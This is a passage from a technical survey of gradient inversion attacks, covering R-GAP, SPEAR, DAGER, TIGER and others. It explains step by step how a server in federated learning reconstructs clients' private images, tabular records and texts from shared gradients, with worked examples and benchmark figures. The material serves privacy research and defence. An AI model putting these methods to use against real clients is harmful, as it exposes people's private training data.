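The pseudoinverse can return a value that the network could never have produced. For example, tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so if the solution contains 1.2, the observer can't undo the activation to reach the previous layer. In *Understanding Training-Data Leakage from Gradients in Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Chen and Campbell (2021) propose COPA (combined optimisation attack), which deals with this by searching for a z whose activation fits the stacked equations. COPA also includes virtual constraints, which the paper calls pull-back constraints. Fully connected layers still need only a division.

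In their tests on two images and four small networks, R-GAP had lower error than COPA in all eight cases with tanh, before any smoothing. With leaky ReLU in the convolutional layers, R-GAP failed on two of the networks, with errors between 3.7 and 31, while COPA's were between 0.05 and 0.26. This is probably because inverting leaky ReLU divides negative values by a small slope, which magnifies their errors. R-GAP still had lower error on the other two networks. The pull-back constraints made little difference.

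Chen and Campbell's security score uses the rank of the stacked system instead of the count of equations, so it accounts for the overlaps. For each convolutional layer, they subtract the number of inputs from the rank, which gives zero or a negative number. They add up these differences, giving more weight to layers near the image. A score of zero means full recovery is possible.

Their follow-up, *Analysing Training-Data Leakage*, lists three sources of error in R-GAP: errors carried over from later layers, the choice of the shortest solution when there are many, and bad conditioning. Its hybrid attack starts from the pseudoinverse solution, then uses gradient matching to choose a better one. The table gives average errors for two images on the same four networks, all with tanh.

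| Missing equations, layer 1 | Missing equations, layer 2 | Score | R-GAP error | Hybrid error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0020 |
| 1,470 | 1,050 | −1,995 | 0.0518 | 0.0322 |
| 2,146 | 0 | −2,146 | 0.0429 | 0.0417 |
| 0 | 4,533 | −2,266 | 0.0531 | 0.0478 |

For these networks, the score ranks the hybrid attack's errors correctly. It does less well with four layers, where a network with a score of −6,211 had an error of 0.014 and one with −2,772 had an error of 0.061. The score does not account for conditioning, as the paper acknowledges, or for virtual constraints, which the paper considers redundant.

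The hybrid method clearly improves on R-GAP where equations are missing, but when the equations determine the image exactly, the extra search only adds error, as the first row shows. On one pretrained network, the hybrid method's error was higher than R-GAP's (0.34 versus 0.22).

### R-CONV and R-CONV++

R-GAP and COPA need z, so they have to invert the activation function, which is impossible for inactive ReLU neurons. R-CONV uses only the gradient constraints, which require ∇z but not z, so it also works with ReLU.

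The number of kernels then determines whether the attack works. Each gradient constraint involves only one input channel, so the observer can solve for the channels one at a time. For each channel, a kernel gives one equation per weight in its square. The 3 × 3 example has nine unknowns, so three 2 × 2 kernels are enough, with 12 equations. Inactive neurons can still prevent full recovery, because an input that feeds only inactive neurons doesn't appear in any equation.

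Eltaras and colleagues cut the last convolutional layer of CNN6 from 128 kernels to 3, and their attack, R-CONV, recovered CIFAR-10 images with an average error of 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ in about 2.5 seconds. R-GAP had an error of 0.0056 on the original CNN6 and took 232 seconds. On LeNet, R-CONV had an error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, again on a version with fewer kernels, compared with 0.093 for gradient matching. These averages cover only the few images shown in the paper, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

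Eltaras and colleagues say that earlier work wrongly reported very few usable gradient constraints in convolutional layers. This is a little unfair to Zhu and Blaschko, who were comparing convolutional layers with fully connected ones and whose index counts one equation for every weight. Eltaras and colleagues also show that gradient constraints can be enough by themselves in late layers, which usually have small grids and many channels.

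Early layers have the opposite shape. A 32 × 32 input needs at least 41 kernels of size 5 × 5, and a 112 × 112 input needs 502, far more than a first layer normally has. *R-CONV++* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the two methods. In experiments on a network with four convolutional layers, Eltaras and colleagues used gradient constraints for the last two and weight constraints for the first two. They recovered 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures almost perfectly, and 112 × 112 pictures with some loss of quality. (Their formula for the weight constraints subtracts the bias after inverting the weights, but the observer has to subtract it first.)

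This again requires an invertible activation function in the early layers, so the combined method doesn't work with ReLU there. R-CONV itself has trouble with GELU and SiLU, smooth functions similar to ReLU that dip below zero before rising. An output of −0.1 can come from two values of z with different slopes, so the output doesn't determine the slope that R-CONV needs to compute ∇z.

R-CONV++ also extends the attack to batches, again only with invertible activations. It assumes that one example dominates each row of the last layer's gradient, divides each row by its bias gradient, and works back from each result. With 100 classes, it recovered all 8 images in a batch of 8, 15 of 16, 24 of 32, and 32 of 48.

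## Batches: splitting an averaged gradient into its examples

When a client averages the gradients of B examples, each row of ∇W mixes B private inputs, and dividing the row by its bias gradient usually gives only a weighted sum of them.

### A sum of B outer products

Averaging adds up the single-example gradients and divides by B. To keep the factor 1/B out of the formulas, let ∇z_k be the output gradient of example k after that division. Then

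**∇W = ∇z_1 x_1ᵀ + … + ∇z_B x_Bᵀ** and **∇b = ∇z_1 + … + ∇z_B**

Suppose the two-output example layer, with both biases at zero, receives two examples:

- Example 1 is the usual input x_1 = (1, 3, 1), with output (3, 2) and ∇z_1 = (0.5, −1).
- Example 2 is x_2 = (2, 1, 0), with output (2, 1) and ∇z_2 = (1, 3).
- The client returns ∇W with rows (2.5, 2.5, 0.5) and (5, 0, −1), and ∇b = (1.5, 2).

Neither row is a multiple of x_1 or x_2. The identities still hold, but only for sums over the batch. The diagonal of ∇W Wᵀ, for instance, is (3.5, 1), the sum of (1.5, −2) from example 1 and (2, 3) from example 2. The observer can compute the totals but cannot split them by example.

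It helps to put the inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, with n rows and B columns, and the output gradients as the columns of ∇Z, with m rows and B columns. The sum is then a single product:

**∇W = ∇Z Xᵀ**

Every row of ∇W is a linear combination of the same B inputs, so the rank of ∇W is at most B. The rank is exactly B if the inputs are linearly independent, the output gradients are also linearly independent, and B is smaller than both m and n. As Bouros and Liavas note, an observer who doesn't know the batch size can then find it by computing the rank. For 20 small colour photographs and a first layer of 200 neurons, ∇W has 614,400 entries but a rank of 20.

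### From one unknown number to B²

An observer can always factor ∇W into a product LR, where L has B columns and R has B rows. Standard software does this with the singular value decomposition. L has the shape of ∇Z and R has the shape of Xᵀ, but they are almost never the real ones. *SPEAR* proves that exactly one invertible B × B matrix Q connects them:

**∇Z = LQ** and **Xᵀ = Q⁻¹R**

L and ∇Z each have B independent columns, and both sets span the column space of ∇W. Each column of ∇Z is therefore a unique combination of the columns of L, so ∇Z = LQ for a unique matrix Q. Substituting this into ∇W = ∇ZXᵀ gives LR = LQXᵀ, and since L has full column rank, R = QXᵀ.

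When B = 1, Q is a single number, the unknown scale. For a batch of 20, Q has 400 entries, so the low rank of ∇W leaves the observer with far fewer unknowns than the 61,440 pixel values in the 20 photographs. But every invertible Q gives inputs and output gradients whose product is ∇W, so the observer can't tell from ∇W alone which Q is right.

In the example, the inputs (3, 4, 1) and (2, 1, 0), with output gradients (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 4), produce the same ∇W as the real batch. The false input (3, 4, 1) is the sum of the two real inputs, x_1 + x_2.

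The information that determines Q must come from elsewhere, and the attacks below differ mainly in where they get it. They also fail for different reasons. An attack's limit is informational if several batches fit everything the observer has, since no amount of computing can then identify the right one. It is computational if only one batch fits but finding it takes too long.

If the batch size B exceeds the layer's number of neurons m, no attack can solve for the inputs from that layer alone, even if the observer knows ∇Z exactly, because each input position gives only m equations for B unknown values. The attack would also need information from other layers or knowledge about the data.

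### Separating images like voices

*Cocktail Party Attack* (Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues, 2022) takes its method from signal processing. When several people talk at once at a party, each microphone in the room records a different mixture of their voices. Blind source separation recovers the voices from these recordings without knowing the volume at which each voice reached each microphone. In a fully connected layer, the private inputs correspond to the voices, the rows of ∇W to the recordings, and the output gradients to the volumes.

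The attack searches for a B × B unmixing matrix that turns B mixed signals into B plausible images. It scores each candidate matrix on these criteria:

- The pixel values of each recovered image should be far from a bell curve. Adding independent signals generally produces something closer to a bell curve, so a mixture scores worse than a single image.
- The rows of the unmixing matrix should point in different directions, so that the search doesn't find the same image twice.
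- Neighbouring pixels should have similar values.

The search is over B² numbers, regardless of the image resolution. Sixteen 224 × 224 colour images have about 2.4 million pixel values, but their unmixing matrix has only 256 entries. Kariyappa and colleagues report good reconstructions from batches of up to 1,024 images. The method doesn't determine each image's sign, so a reconstruction may be a negative, which a person can easily recognise.

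If convolutional layers come first, the attack recovers the features that enter the first fully connected layer, and a separate search then looks for images that produce those features. Bouros and Liavas tested the feature step on the convolutional network VGG-16. For batches of 16 to 256 images, the recovered features had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95 with the real ones, where 1 means their directions match exactly.

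The results are approximate because the criteria describe typical images, and no real batch meets them exactly. For example, two photographs of beaches aren't independent signals. The results also get worse in large batches. Bouros and Liavas measured their quality with LPIPS, a distance between images that tracks human judgement and is zero for identical images. On a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, LPIPS rose from 0.16 for a batch of 16 to 0.58 for a batch of 256.

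### SPEAR: using the zeros that ReLU leaves

In an untrained layer, ReLU makes about half the entries of ∇Z exactly zero. Mixing the columns of ∇Z removes most of these zeros, so the correct Q is the one that restores them.

*SPEAR* searches for Q one column at a time. Suppose the observer picks B − 1 neurons that all happen to be inactive for example k. Column k of ∇Z is then zero in those rows. Since that column equals L times q_k, the k-th column of Q, q_k solves B − 1 known linear equations in B unknowns. If the equations are independent, they determine q_k up to scale, and the observer needs to know nothing else about ∇Z.

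The observer can't see which neurons were inactive for which example, so the attack guesses:

1. Factor ∇W into L and R, and read off B from the rank.
2. Pick B − 1 rows of L at random and compute the direction q that those rows send to zero.
3. Multiply all of L by q. If enough entries of the result are zero, keep q as a candidate, unless it duplicates an earlier one.
4. Once there are at least B candidates, choose the B independent ones that give the most zeros.
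5. Set their scales with the bias gradient and compute the inputs.
6. Run the inputs through the layer and check that the zeros of ∇Z fall exactly where the outputs are negative or zero. If they don't, swap candidates to improve the match, or go back to step 2.

Here are five neurons from a wider layer, for a batch of three examples. The observer has only L and cannot see the second column.

| Neuron | Row of ∇Z | Row of L | Times (1, 1, −1) | Times (1, 4, −3) |
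|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 2, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 3) | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Picking neurons 1 and 2 gives the direction q = (1, 1, −1). The observer chose q to produce zeros at those two neurons, so they are not evidence that q gives a column of ∇Z. But neuron 3 gives a zero as well, and the result is the third column of ∇Z. Picking neurons 1 and 4 gives q = (1, 4, −3), which produces zeros at those two neurons and no others.

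With a batch of 20 and a layer of 400 neurons, a true direction has about 200 zeros and only 19 are forced, so true directions are easy to recognize. At that width, SPEAR discards candidates in which fewer than 39.5% of the entries are zero, which rejects a true direction less than once in 100,000 times.

SPEAR needs B − 1 neurons that are inactive for the same example, whether or not the other neurons are active for it. No neuron has to be active for only one example, and every neuron in the table is active for two.

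The observer can find the scales from the bias gradient ∇b. It is the sum of the columns of ∇Z, so it equals L times the sum of the columns of Q. In the table, ∇b = (3, 3, 0, 2, 2), and the only vector that L maps to it is (0, 0, 1). The observer writes this vector as a combination of the B directions already found, and the coefficients are the scales. Without a bias, each example's scale would stay unknown, just as it would for a single example. The order of the examples stays unknown either way, which makes no difference to their privacy.

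### What the guessing costs

The chance that 19 random neurons are all inactive for one particular example is 1 in 2¹⁹, or about 1 in 524,000. With 20 examples to hit, roughly one guess in 26,000 has the right pattern of zeros, and the observer has to hit every example at least once. *SPEAR* derives a formula for the expected number of guesses, which gives these values:

| Batch size | Expected guesses |
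|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 × 10⁵ |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10⁶ |
| 24 | 4.1 × 10⁷ |
| 32 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 3.3 × 10³⁰ |

The formula matched the measured counts for a layer with 2,000 neurons. A layer with 200 neurons needed about 20 times as many guesses. SPEAR stops after two billion guesses, which a graphics processor tests quickly in batches of 10,000.

At a batch size of 20, on a six-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, SPEAR recovered 99 of 100 batches on each of five image sets. The average PSNR was between 99 and 126, and a batch took between one and three minutes. Resolution hardly mattered, since pictures of 720 × 720 pixels took 2.6 minutes, the same as handwritten digits. On 256 × 256 pictures, SPEAR reached a PSNR of 124.2 in two minutes without being given the labels. The search by Geiping and colleagues was given the correct labels and reached 19.6 in 18 minutes.

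At a batch size of 24, the success rate for the 200-neuron layer fell to 63%, because SPEAR ran out of guesses on more batches. With 2,000 neurons, it still recovered every batch. The limit is computational, since the gradient almost certainly determines the batch as long as B is well below m. *SPEAR* bounds the small probability that even a search through every possible set of rows would fail.

Better guesses therefore help. One version of SPEAR first runs the search of Geiping and colleagues to get rough images, feeds them through the layer, and records which outputs are most negative for each image. Those neurons are probably inactive for the real image too, so the attack picks its rows from them. It recovered all ten test batches of 50 and six of ten batches of 100. In the four failures it still found more than 97 of the 100 directions. The test was small, but according to the table above,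 blind guessing would have been infeasible at both sizes.

SPEAR also works on later layers, whose inputs contain zeros because they are outputs of an earlier ReLU. Recovering the input to the fifth layer of an untrained network took 70 minutes and succeeded for 83% of batches, because the biases largely determined which neurons were active at initialisation. After 5,000 training steps, the same recovery took under a minute.

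In a convolutional network, only the features can be recovered exactly, not the images. On VGG-16 with batches of 16, the features SPEAR recovered had a cosine similarity of 0.984 with the real ones, compared with 0.939 for the Cocktail Party Attack. SPEAR's final images were only slightly better, with an LPIPS of 0.36 compared with 0.39.

### SPEAR++: searching instead of guessing

*SPEAR++* (2025) keeps the factorisation, filtering and bias scaling, but replaces the random guesses with an optimiser. Writing a known matrix L as a sparse matrix times an unknown square matrix is an old computer science problem called sparsely-used dictionary learning, and good algorithms for it exist.

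The attack looks for a direction q that makes Lq as sparse as possible. The number of zeros doesn't change smoothly, so the optimiser minimises the sum of the absolute values of Lq instead. Among vectors of the same length, that sum is smaller for those concentrated in a few entries. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a length of about 1, but their sums are 1 and 1.42. SPEAR++ first rescales L so that every q of length 1 gives an Lq of length 1, which makes the sums comparable. It then runs the optimiser from a million random directions and keeps the results for which Lq is sparse enough.

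The running time appears to grow polynomially with the batch size instead of exponentially. The table gives the share of 100 batches with an average PSNR above 90.

| Neurons | Batch size | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 25 | 77% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 7% |

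A simpler optimiser raised the last figure to 77%, though it did worse in almost every other case. SPEAR++ barely improves on SPEAR for the narrow layer, so nearly all of its gain is in wide layers.

For each layer width, recovery collapses beyond a certain batch size, which grows more slowly than the width. The gradient probably still determines the batch beyond that size. With 200 neurons and a batch of 30, about 100 neurons are inactive for each example, and 29 independent rows of zeros are enough to fix that example's direction. *SPEAR++* reports more false solutions as the ratio of neurons to examples falls, which suggests that the optimiser is getting stuck.

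### The hidden subset sum problem

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfect Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, split ∇Z into the derivatives and a matrix of zeros and ones that records which examples activate which neurons. They then assume that every derivative equals one, so each row of ∇W is the sum of the inputs that activated the corresponding neuron, up to the factor 1/B. Recovering both the inputs and which of them are in each sum is the hidden subset sum problem, which cryptographers have studied for decades.

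If three examples have the values 3, 5 and 9 in some pixel, for example, the gradient entries for that pixel might be 8, 12, 14 and 17, and the observer has to work out which sums these are. With thousands of pixels sharing the same subsets, this is feasible:

1. Round the gradient to whole numbers and look for short whole-number vectors y for which y∇W is zero modulo some large number.
2. If y is short enough, it must also give zero when multiplied by the hidden matrix of zeros and ones.
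3. Find the whole-number vectors that every such y cancels. The hidden columns are among them, and they stand out because they contain only zeros and ones.
4. With the subsets known, solve a linear system for the inputs.

The attack recovered batches of 10 with zero error on three datasets, and a batch of 40 photographs all labeled "cat". Repeated labels hinder many gradient-matching attacks but do not affect this one.

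The assumption fails in a real network, where the derivatives differ from neuron to neuron and from example to example, and many are negative, as in the table for SPEAR. The columns of ∇Z then contain no pattern of zeros and ones for step 3 to find. Li and colleagues suggest extending the method to small whole-number weights but leave this open, and real derivatives aren't small whole numbers either. SPEAR uses the same on-off pattern but only needs the derivatives of inactive neurons to be zero, so the other derivatives can take any value.

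Li and colleagues estimate that the running time grows as B⁹, so doubling the batch size makes the attack 512 times slower. They offer this as an explanation of why other attacks get worse with large batches. But this computational limit applies only to the known lattice algorithms and isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of recovering a batch. SPEAR++ recovers batches of 150 with a different method.

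### What the bias gradient adds without zeros

Neither version of SPEAR works without exact zeros, but the bias gradient still narrows down Q. Bouros and Liavas proved that dividing a row of ∇W by its bias derivative gives a combination of the inputs whose weights add up to 1. In the two-example batch:

- The top row gives (2.5, 2.5, 0.5) / 1.5 = (1.67, 1.67, 0.33), which is ⅓ of x_1 plus ⅔ of x_2.
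- The bottom row gives (5, 0, −1) / 2 = (2.5, 0, −0.5), which is −½ of x_1 plus 1½ of x_2.

The weights add up to 1 because the bias derivative is the sum of the same ∇z values that multiply the inputs. Such combinations form the affine hull of the inputs, which is a line through two points, a plane through three, and so on. The observer can find the line from the two ratios and knows that both private inputs lie on it.

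This rules out the double exposure, because the false output gradients (0.5, −1) and (0.5, 4) add up to (1, 3), not to the (1.5, 2) that the client sent. An average is still possible. Replacing x_1 with (1.5, 2, 0.5), the midpoint of the two inputs, and the output gradients with (1, −2) and (0.5, 4) reproduces both ∇W and ∇b. If the entries are pixel values, they can't be negative, so the candidates are limited to the part of the line through x_1 and x_2 that lies between (0, 5, 2) and (2, 1, 0). The real x_2 is one end of this segment, but the observer can't determine that from this layer's gradient.

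The constraint removes B of the B² unknowns in Q, which is 16 of 256 for a batch of 16 and less than 1% for a batch of 128. SPEAR already uses the same equation to set its scales, so the new part is using it to guide a search when there are no zeros.

Bouros and Liavas add this constraint to their gradient-matching search, either as a penalty or by allowing only images inside the hull. They also test a linear version, which ignores the bias and requires only that each input be a linear combination of the rows of ∇W. The table gives LPIPS scores with the constraints used as penalties, for a leaky-ReLU network with three fully connected layers trained on Tiny-ImageNet.

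| Batch size | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching alone | 0.115 | 0.329 | 0.406 | 0.556 |
| Cocktail Party Attack | 0.156 | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.394 |
| With linear constraint | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.127 | 0.355 |
| With affine constraint | 0.054 | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.331 |

The big improvement comes from the low rank. The affine version is better than the linear one only for the larger batches, which isn't surprising because it removes so few additional unknowns. Each score averages only five batches, so the small differences may not mean much.

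With ordinary ReLU on the same images, the constrained searches did much worse than the Cocktail Party Attack at batch sizes of 32 and above. The observer needs at least B usable rows to find the hull of B inputs, but at most ten neurons in the second layer were active. Zeros help SPEAR in the first layer, but in the second layer they left these searches with too few usable rows.

Its searches also tend to find the same picture more than once. Searching for 32 images from a batch of 16 improved the LPIPS score on CIFAR-10 from 0.161 to 0.034 (lower is better), counting only the best 16. An attacker would have to pick out the good ones, which is easy with photographs but harder with data such as medical records.

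### Language models: checking words against the gradient

Text is different because the observer knows every possible input in advance. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a vector of d numbers, for each one. The embeddings pass through a stack of attention layers, which let tokens influence one another. Each attention layer starts with fully connected layers that process every token separately.

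Each token contributes its own outer product to ∇W, so the relevant count is the total number of tokens T in the batch, not the number of texts. If T is smaller than d and the output gradients are linearly independent, the rows of ∇W span the same space as the embeddings of the client's tokens.

The attack in *DAGER* (2024) tests each token in the vocabulary against this space. Suppose the two examples above were tokens. The rows (2.5, 2.5, 0.5) and (5, 0, −1) span a plane, and a vector (v_1, v_2, v_3) lies in it if −v_1 + 2v_2 − 5v_3 = 0. If the vocabulary contains four tokens:

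- (1, 3, 1) gives −1 + 6 − 5 = 0, so it was in the batch.
- (2, 1, 0) gives −2 + 2 − 0 = 0, so it was too.
- (1, 1, 1) gives −4 and (0, 2, 1) gives −1, so neither was.

The observer never needs Q. A wrong token could lie in the plane by coincidence, but this is very unlikely for real embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. In practice, rounding keeps even a correct token's distance to the space from being exactly zero, so DAGER accepts a token if its distance is below a threshold.

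This gives a bag of tokens, which DAGER puts in order using the second attention layer. In a decoder, the type of model that generates text, each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The observer can therefore start with a first token and try each candidate for the next one. For each candidate, the observer runs the short sequence through the first layer and checks whether the result lies in the space spanned by the second layer's gradient. Only correct beginnings pass, so the observer can recover the text one token at a time. In a batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens on GPT-2, the first layer cut the possible starting tokens from about 50,000 to under 300, and the second left only the correct 32.

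DAGER's accuracy depends mostly on d. The table gives ROUGE-1, the percentage of words that the recovered and real texts share, for two sets of short texts.

| Batch size | GPT-2 (d = 768), grammar examples | GPT-2, film reviews | LLaMa-2 7B (d = 4,096), grammar examples | LLaMa-2 7B, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| 64 | 100 | 2.8 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 30.3 | 0 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

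On GPT-2 with a batch of eight, an earlier attack that combined gradient matching with a language model scored below 10 on these texts, while DAGER scored at or very near 100. DAGER also recovered a single 512-token passage from a court judgment perfectly, so it isn't limited to short texts.

The collapse on GPT-2 comes from a lack of information in the gradients, at least for the layers that DAGER uses. Once T reaches d, the embeddings can span the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary passes the test. Treating the rank as slightly lower than it is recovers some text, which explains the 30.3. A bigger model has a larger d, so its gradients can expose more text, although a batch of 128 on LLaMa-2 took over two hours.

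A smaller informational limit applies to models trained to predict the next token. The last token of each text is only a target, so it never enters the layer as an input that affects the loss, and this test can't find it.

Encoders, models used to classify or compare texts, are limited by computation instead. Every position depends on every token, so the observer can't check the beginning of a text on its own and has to try whole texts. DAGER limits the search to ten million sequences per attempt. On the encoder BERT, it scored 100 for single texts but between 37 and 74 for batches of eight.

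Earlier exact attacks on transformers, the architecture behind all these models, were more limited. APRIL, for example, worked only for a batch of one, according to *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026). TIGER replaces DAGER's yes-or-no test with a search. It starts from random embeddings, moves them as close as possible to the spaces spanned by the gradients of the first 15 layers, and then rounds each one to the nearest token. When the gradient is slightly noisy or imprecise, a threshold test like DAGER's breaks down, but a search can still get close to the right embeddings.

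On clean gradients from decoders, TIGER improves modestly on DAGER. With 16-token texts on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, TIGER scored 98.8 for a single text and 92.2 for a batch of eight, compared with 93.7 and 85.8 for DAGER.

Encoders benefit more. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that ordering the tokens of just two 16-token texts by brute force would mean checking about 10³⁵ arrangements on their encoder, whose embeddings don't record position. TIGER instead searches for all the embeddings at once. On its own, this search tends to produce the same text several times, because copies of one correct text all lie in the right space. They therefore also required the recovered embeddings to span the whole space together. Without this requirement, ROUGE-1 fell from 72 to 41 for batches of four 32-token texts.

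| Batch size (16-token texts) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, ROUGE-1 | 90.8 | 87.8 | 80.9 | 71.0 | 60.3 |
| TIGER, ROUGE-L | 86.7 | 75.9 | 66.6 | 56.7 | 50.7 |
| Earlier search with a language model, ROUGE-1 | 9.8 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 23.3 |

ROUGE-L also takes word order into account, which TIGER recovers less well than the words themselves. For a single text of 256 tokens, it scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L, so it found most of the words but put many of them in the wrong place. The gradients of the later layers do depend on word order, so these errors are probably due to a limit of the search. Kalikman and colleagues suggest using a language model to rearrange the words afterwards.

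## Isolating single examples and subtracting them

SPEAR and SPEAR++ need a batch no larger than the layer's number of inputs, which is a problem for tables with only a few columns. Another way to recover examples from a batch uses neurons that are active for exactly one example, and it does not have this limit.

If only one example activates a neuron, dividing the neuron's row of ∇W by its bias derivative gives that example exactly, even in a batch of thousands. If several examples activate the neuron, the ratio is a mixture of them whose weights add up to 1 but can be negative. A person can usually recognize and discard a mixture of photographs, because it looks like a double exposure or has impossible pixel values, but may mistake a mixture of medical records for a real one.

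### Exclusive neurons

Pan and colleagues analysed these neurons in 2022 and called them "exclusively activated neurons". Their analysis mostly leaves out biases, so it finds isolated examples by comparing rows of the last layer's weight gradient. Suppose an example has p − y = (0.7, −0.8, 0.1) and is the only one to activate two neurons in the layer before, with activations 2 and 5. The matching columns of the last layer's gradient are (1.4, −1.6, 0.2) and (3.5, −4, 0.5). In both columns, the first entry divided by the second is −0.875. Columns that several examples contribute to almost never have the same ratio, so a repeated ratio marks an isolated example, and the position of the negative entry gives its label.

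The observer can then work backwards, because an exclusive neuron's row in the previous layer's weight gradient is nonzero only where its example activated the neurons feeding into it. Once the observer knows which neurons each example activated, the remaining equations for the inputs are linear. Pan and colleagues prove that this recovers all the labels, and the inputs within an error bound, if every example has at least two exclusive neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each other ReLU layer.

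They also prove that infinitely many batches give the same gradient if the first layer has no exclusive neurons and fewer neurons than the batch has examples. With eight medical scans and a first layer of seven neurons, they altered the images beyond recognition while changing the gradient by only about one part in 10⁸.

That second result depends mostly on the batch size, since a layer with fewer neurons than examples can't determine the inputs on its own. Exclusive neurons overcome this limit only for the examples they isolate. SPEAR later showed that when the batch is smaller than the layer, a lack of exclusive neurons gives very little protection. Most real batches lie between Pan and colleagues' two conditions, with exclusive neurons for some examples but not others.

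### Only the corners

Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025), in *Cutting Through Privacy*, showed that isolation has a geometric limit. If each record has two columns, the records can be plotted as points in two dimensions. A ReLU neuron then corresponds to a straight line and is active for the points on one side of it. The neuron isolates a record only if its line separates that record from all the others. This is possible only for the corners of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. The same holds with more columns, where the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Isolation alone therefore recovers at most the corners, however many neurons the layer has.

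For B random records with n columns, Diana and colleagues bound how fast the expected number of corners can grow:

- B^((n−1)/(n+1)) for records spread evenly through a ball
- (log B)^(n−1) for records spread evenly through a cube
- (log B)^((n−1)/2) for normally distributed records

All three grow more slowly than B, so the share of the batch that isolation can recover falls towards zero as B grows. When records have two columns and are spread evenly over a square, about 12 of 100 records are corners, but only about 24 of 10,000.

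The limit is severe for a handful of columns and weak for hundreds. With 561 columns, the exponent for the ball is 0.996, so nearly every record can be a corner. Diana and colleagues tested an earlier isolation attack on HARUS, a table of 561 measurements from phones worn at the waist. It recovered 10% of a batch of 128 in one round, but 79% after 50 rounds with new random weights each time. The single round recovered so few because the layer had too few neurons pointing in useful directions, not because of the hull, since all the records recovered over the 50 rounds must have been corners. Diana and colleagues argue that real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have columns, which would make the limit tighter. But the theorem assumes continuous values, and in a table of yes-or-no answers, every distinct record is a corner.

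### Recover, subtract, repeat

An observer who has recovered a corner can compute its gradient and subtract it, leaving the gradient of a smaller batch whose hull has new corners. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi based their September 2026 attack on this idea, which they took from Luby transform codes. These codes protect messages against lost data by sending many combinations of the message's pieces. The receiver finds a combination with only one unknown piece, recovers that piece, removes it from all the other combinations and repeats.

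The attack applies to classifiers whose first layer is fully connected and followed by ReLU. It repeats four steps:

1. Divide each row of ∇W by its bias derivative. This gives one candidate per neuron. Merge candidates that are the same.
2. Run each candidate through the server's own copy of the model and compute, for every possible label, the bias gradient it would produce at the neurons it came from.
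3. If one label reproduces the observed bias gradient, accept the candidate with that label. If none does, treat it as a mixture and leave it.
4. Compute the full first-layer gradient of the accepted examples and subtract it from ∇W and ∇b.

The check in steps 2 and 3 is called certification. It matters because subtracting a mixture would add an error to every later candidate. The check needs no outside data because the server knows all the weights.

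In a small example, a network with two inputs, three neurons and two classes receives the batch x_1 = (1, 1), x_2 = (2, 3) and x_3 = (3, 5). These points lie on a line with x_2 in the middle, so no neuron can isolate x_2 at the start.

| Neuron | Weights | Bias | Output for x_1 | Output for x_2 | Output for x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | −4 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | −4 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
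| 3 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last layer computes the score s = 2a_1 − a_2 + a_3 − 1, and the probability of class A is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). All three examples have a score of 0, so the model gives each class a probability of one half. The derivative with respect to s is therefore −0.5 if the label is A and 0.5 if it is B. Suppose x_1 has label A and the others have label B, and the client adds up the gradients instead of averaging them, to avoid a factor of 3. The observer's first pass gives these candidates:

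| Neuron | Row of ∇W | ∇b | Candidate | Predicted ∇b, label A | Predicted ∇b, label B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 5) | 1 | (3, 5) | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−2.5, −4) | −1 | (2.5, 4) | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| 3 | (2, 3.5) | 0.5 | (4, 7) | −0.12 | 0.88 |

Only the first candidate matches, with label B. The second is the average of x_2 and x_3. The third is x_2 + x_3 − x_1, which lies outside the range of the data.

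- The observer subtracts the gradient of (3, 5) with label B. The rows of ∇W become (0, 0), (−1, −1.5) and (0.5, 1), and ∇b becomes (0, −0.5, 0).
- Neuron 2 now gives (−1, −1.5) / (−0.5) = (2, 3). The predicted bias derivative for label B is −0.5, which matches. Neuron 3 gives no candidate in this pass, because the derivatives of x_1 and x_2 cancel.
- After the observer subtracts (2, 3), neuron 3 has the row (−0.5, −0.5) and the bias derivative −0.5. The ratio is (1, 1), and the check gives label A.

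Without neuron 1, the process could not have started, because the other two neurons are each active for at least two examples.

### How much an honest-but-curious server recovers

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested the attack on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and random initial weights, using 64-bit precision. The table gives the average share of examples that the attack recovered from one FedSGD round without changing the model.

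| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 88.1% | 26.8% |
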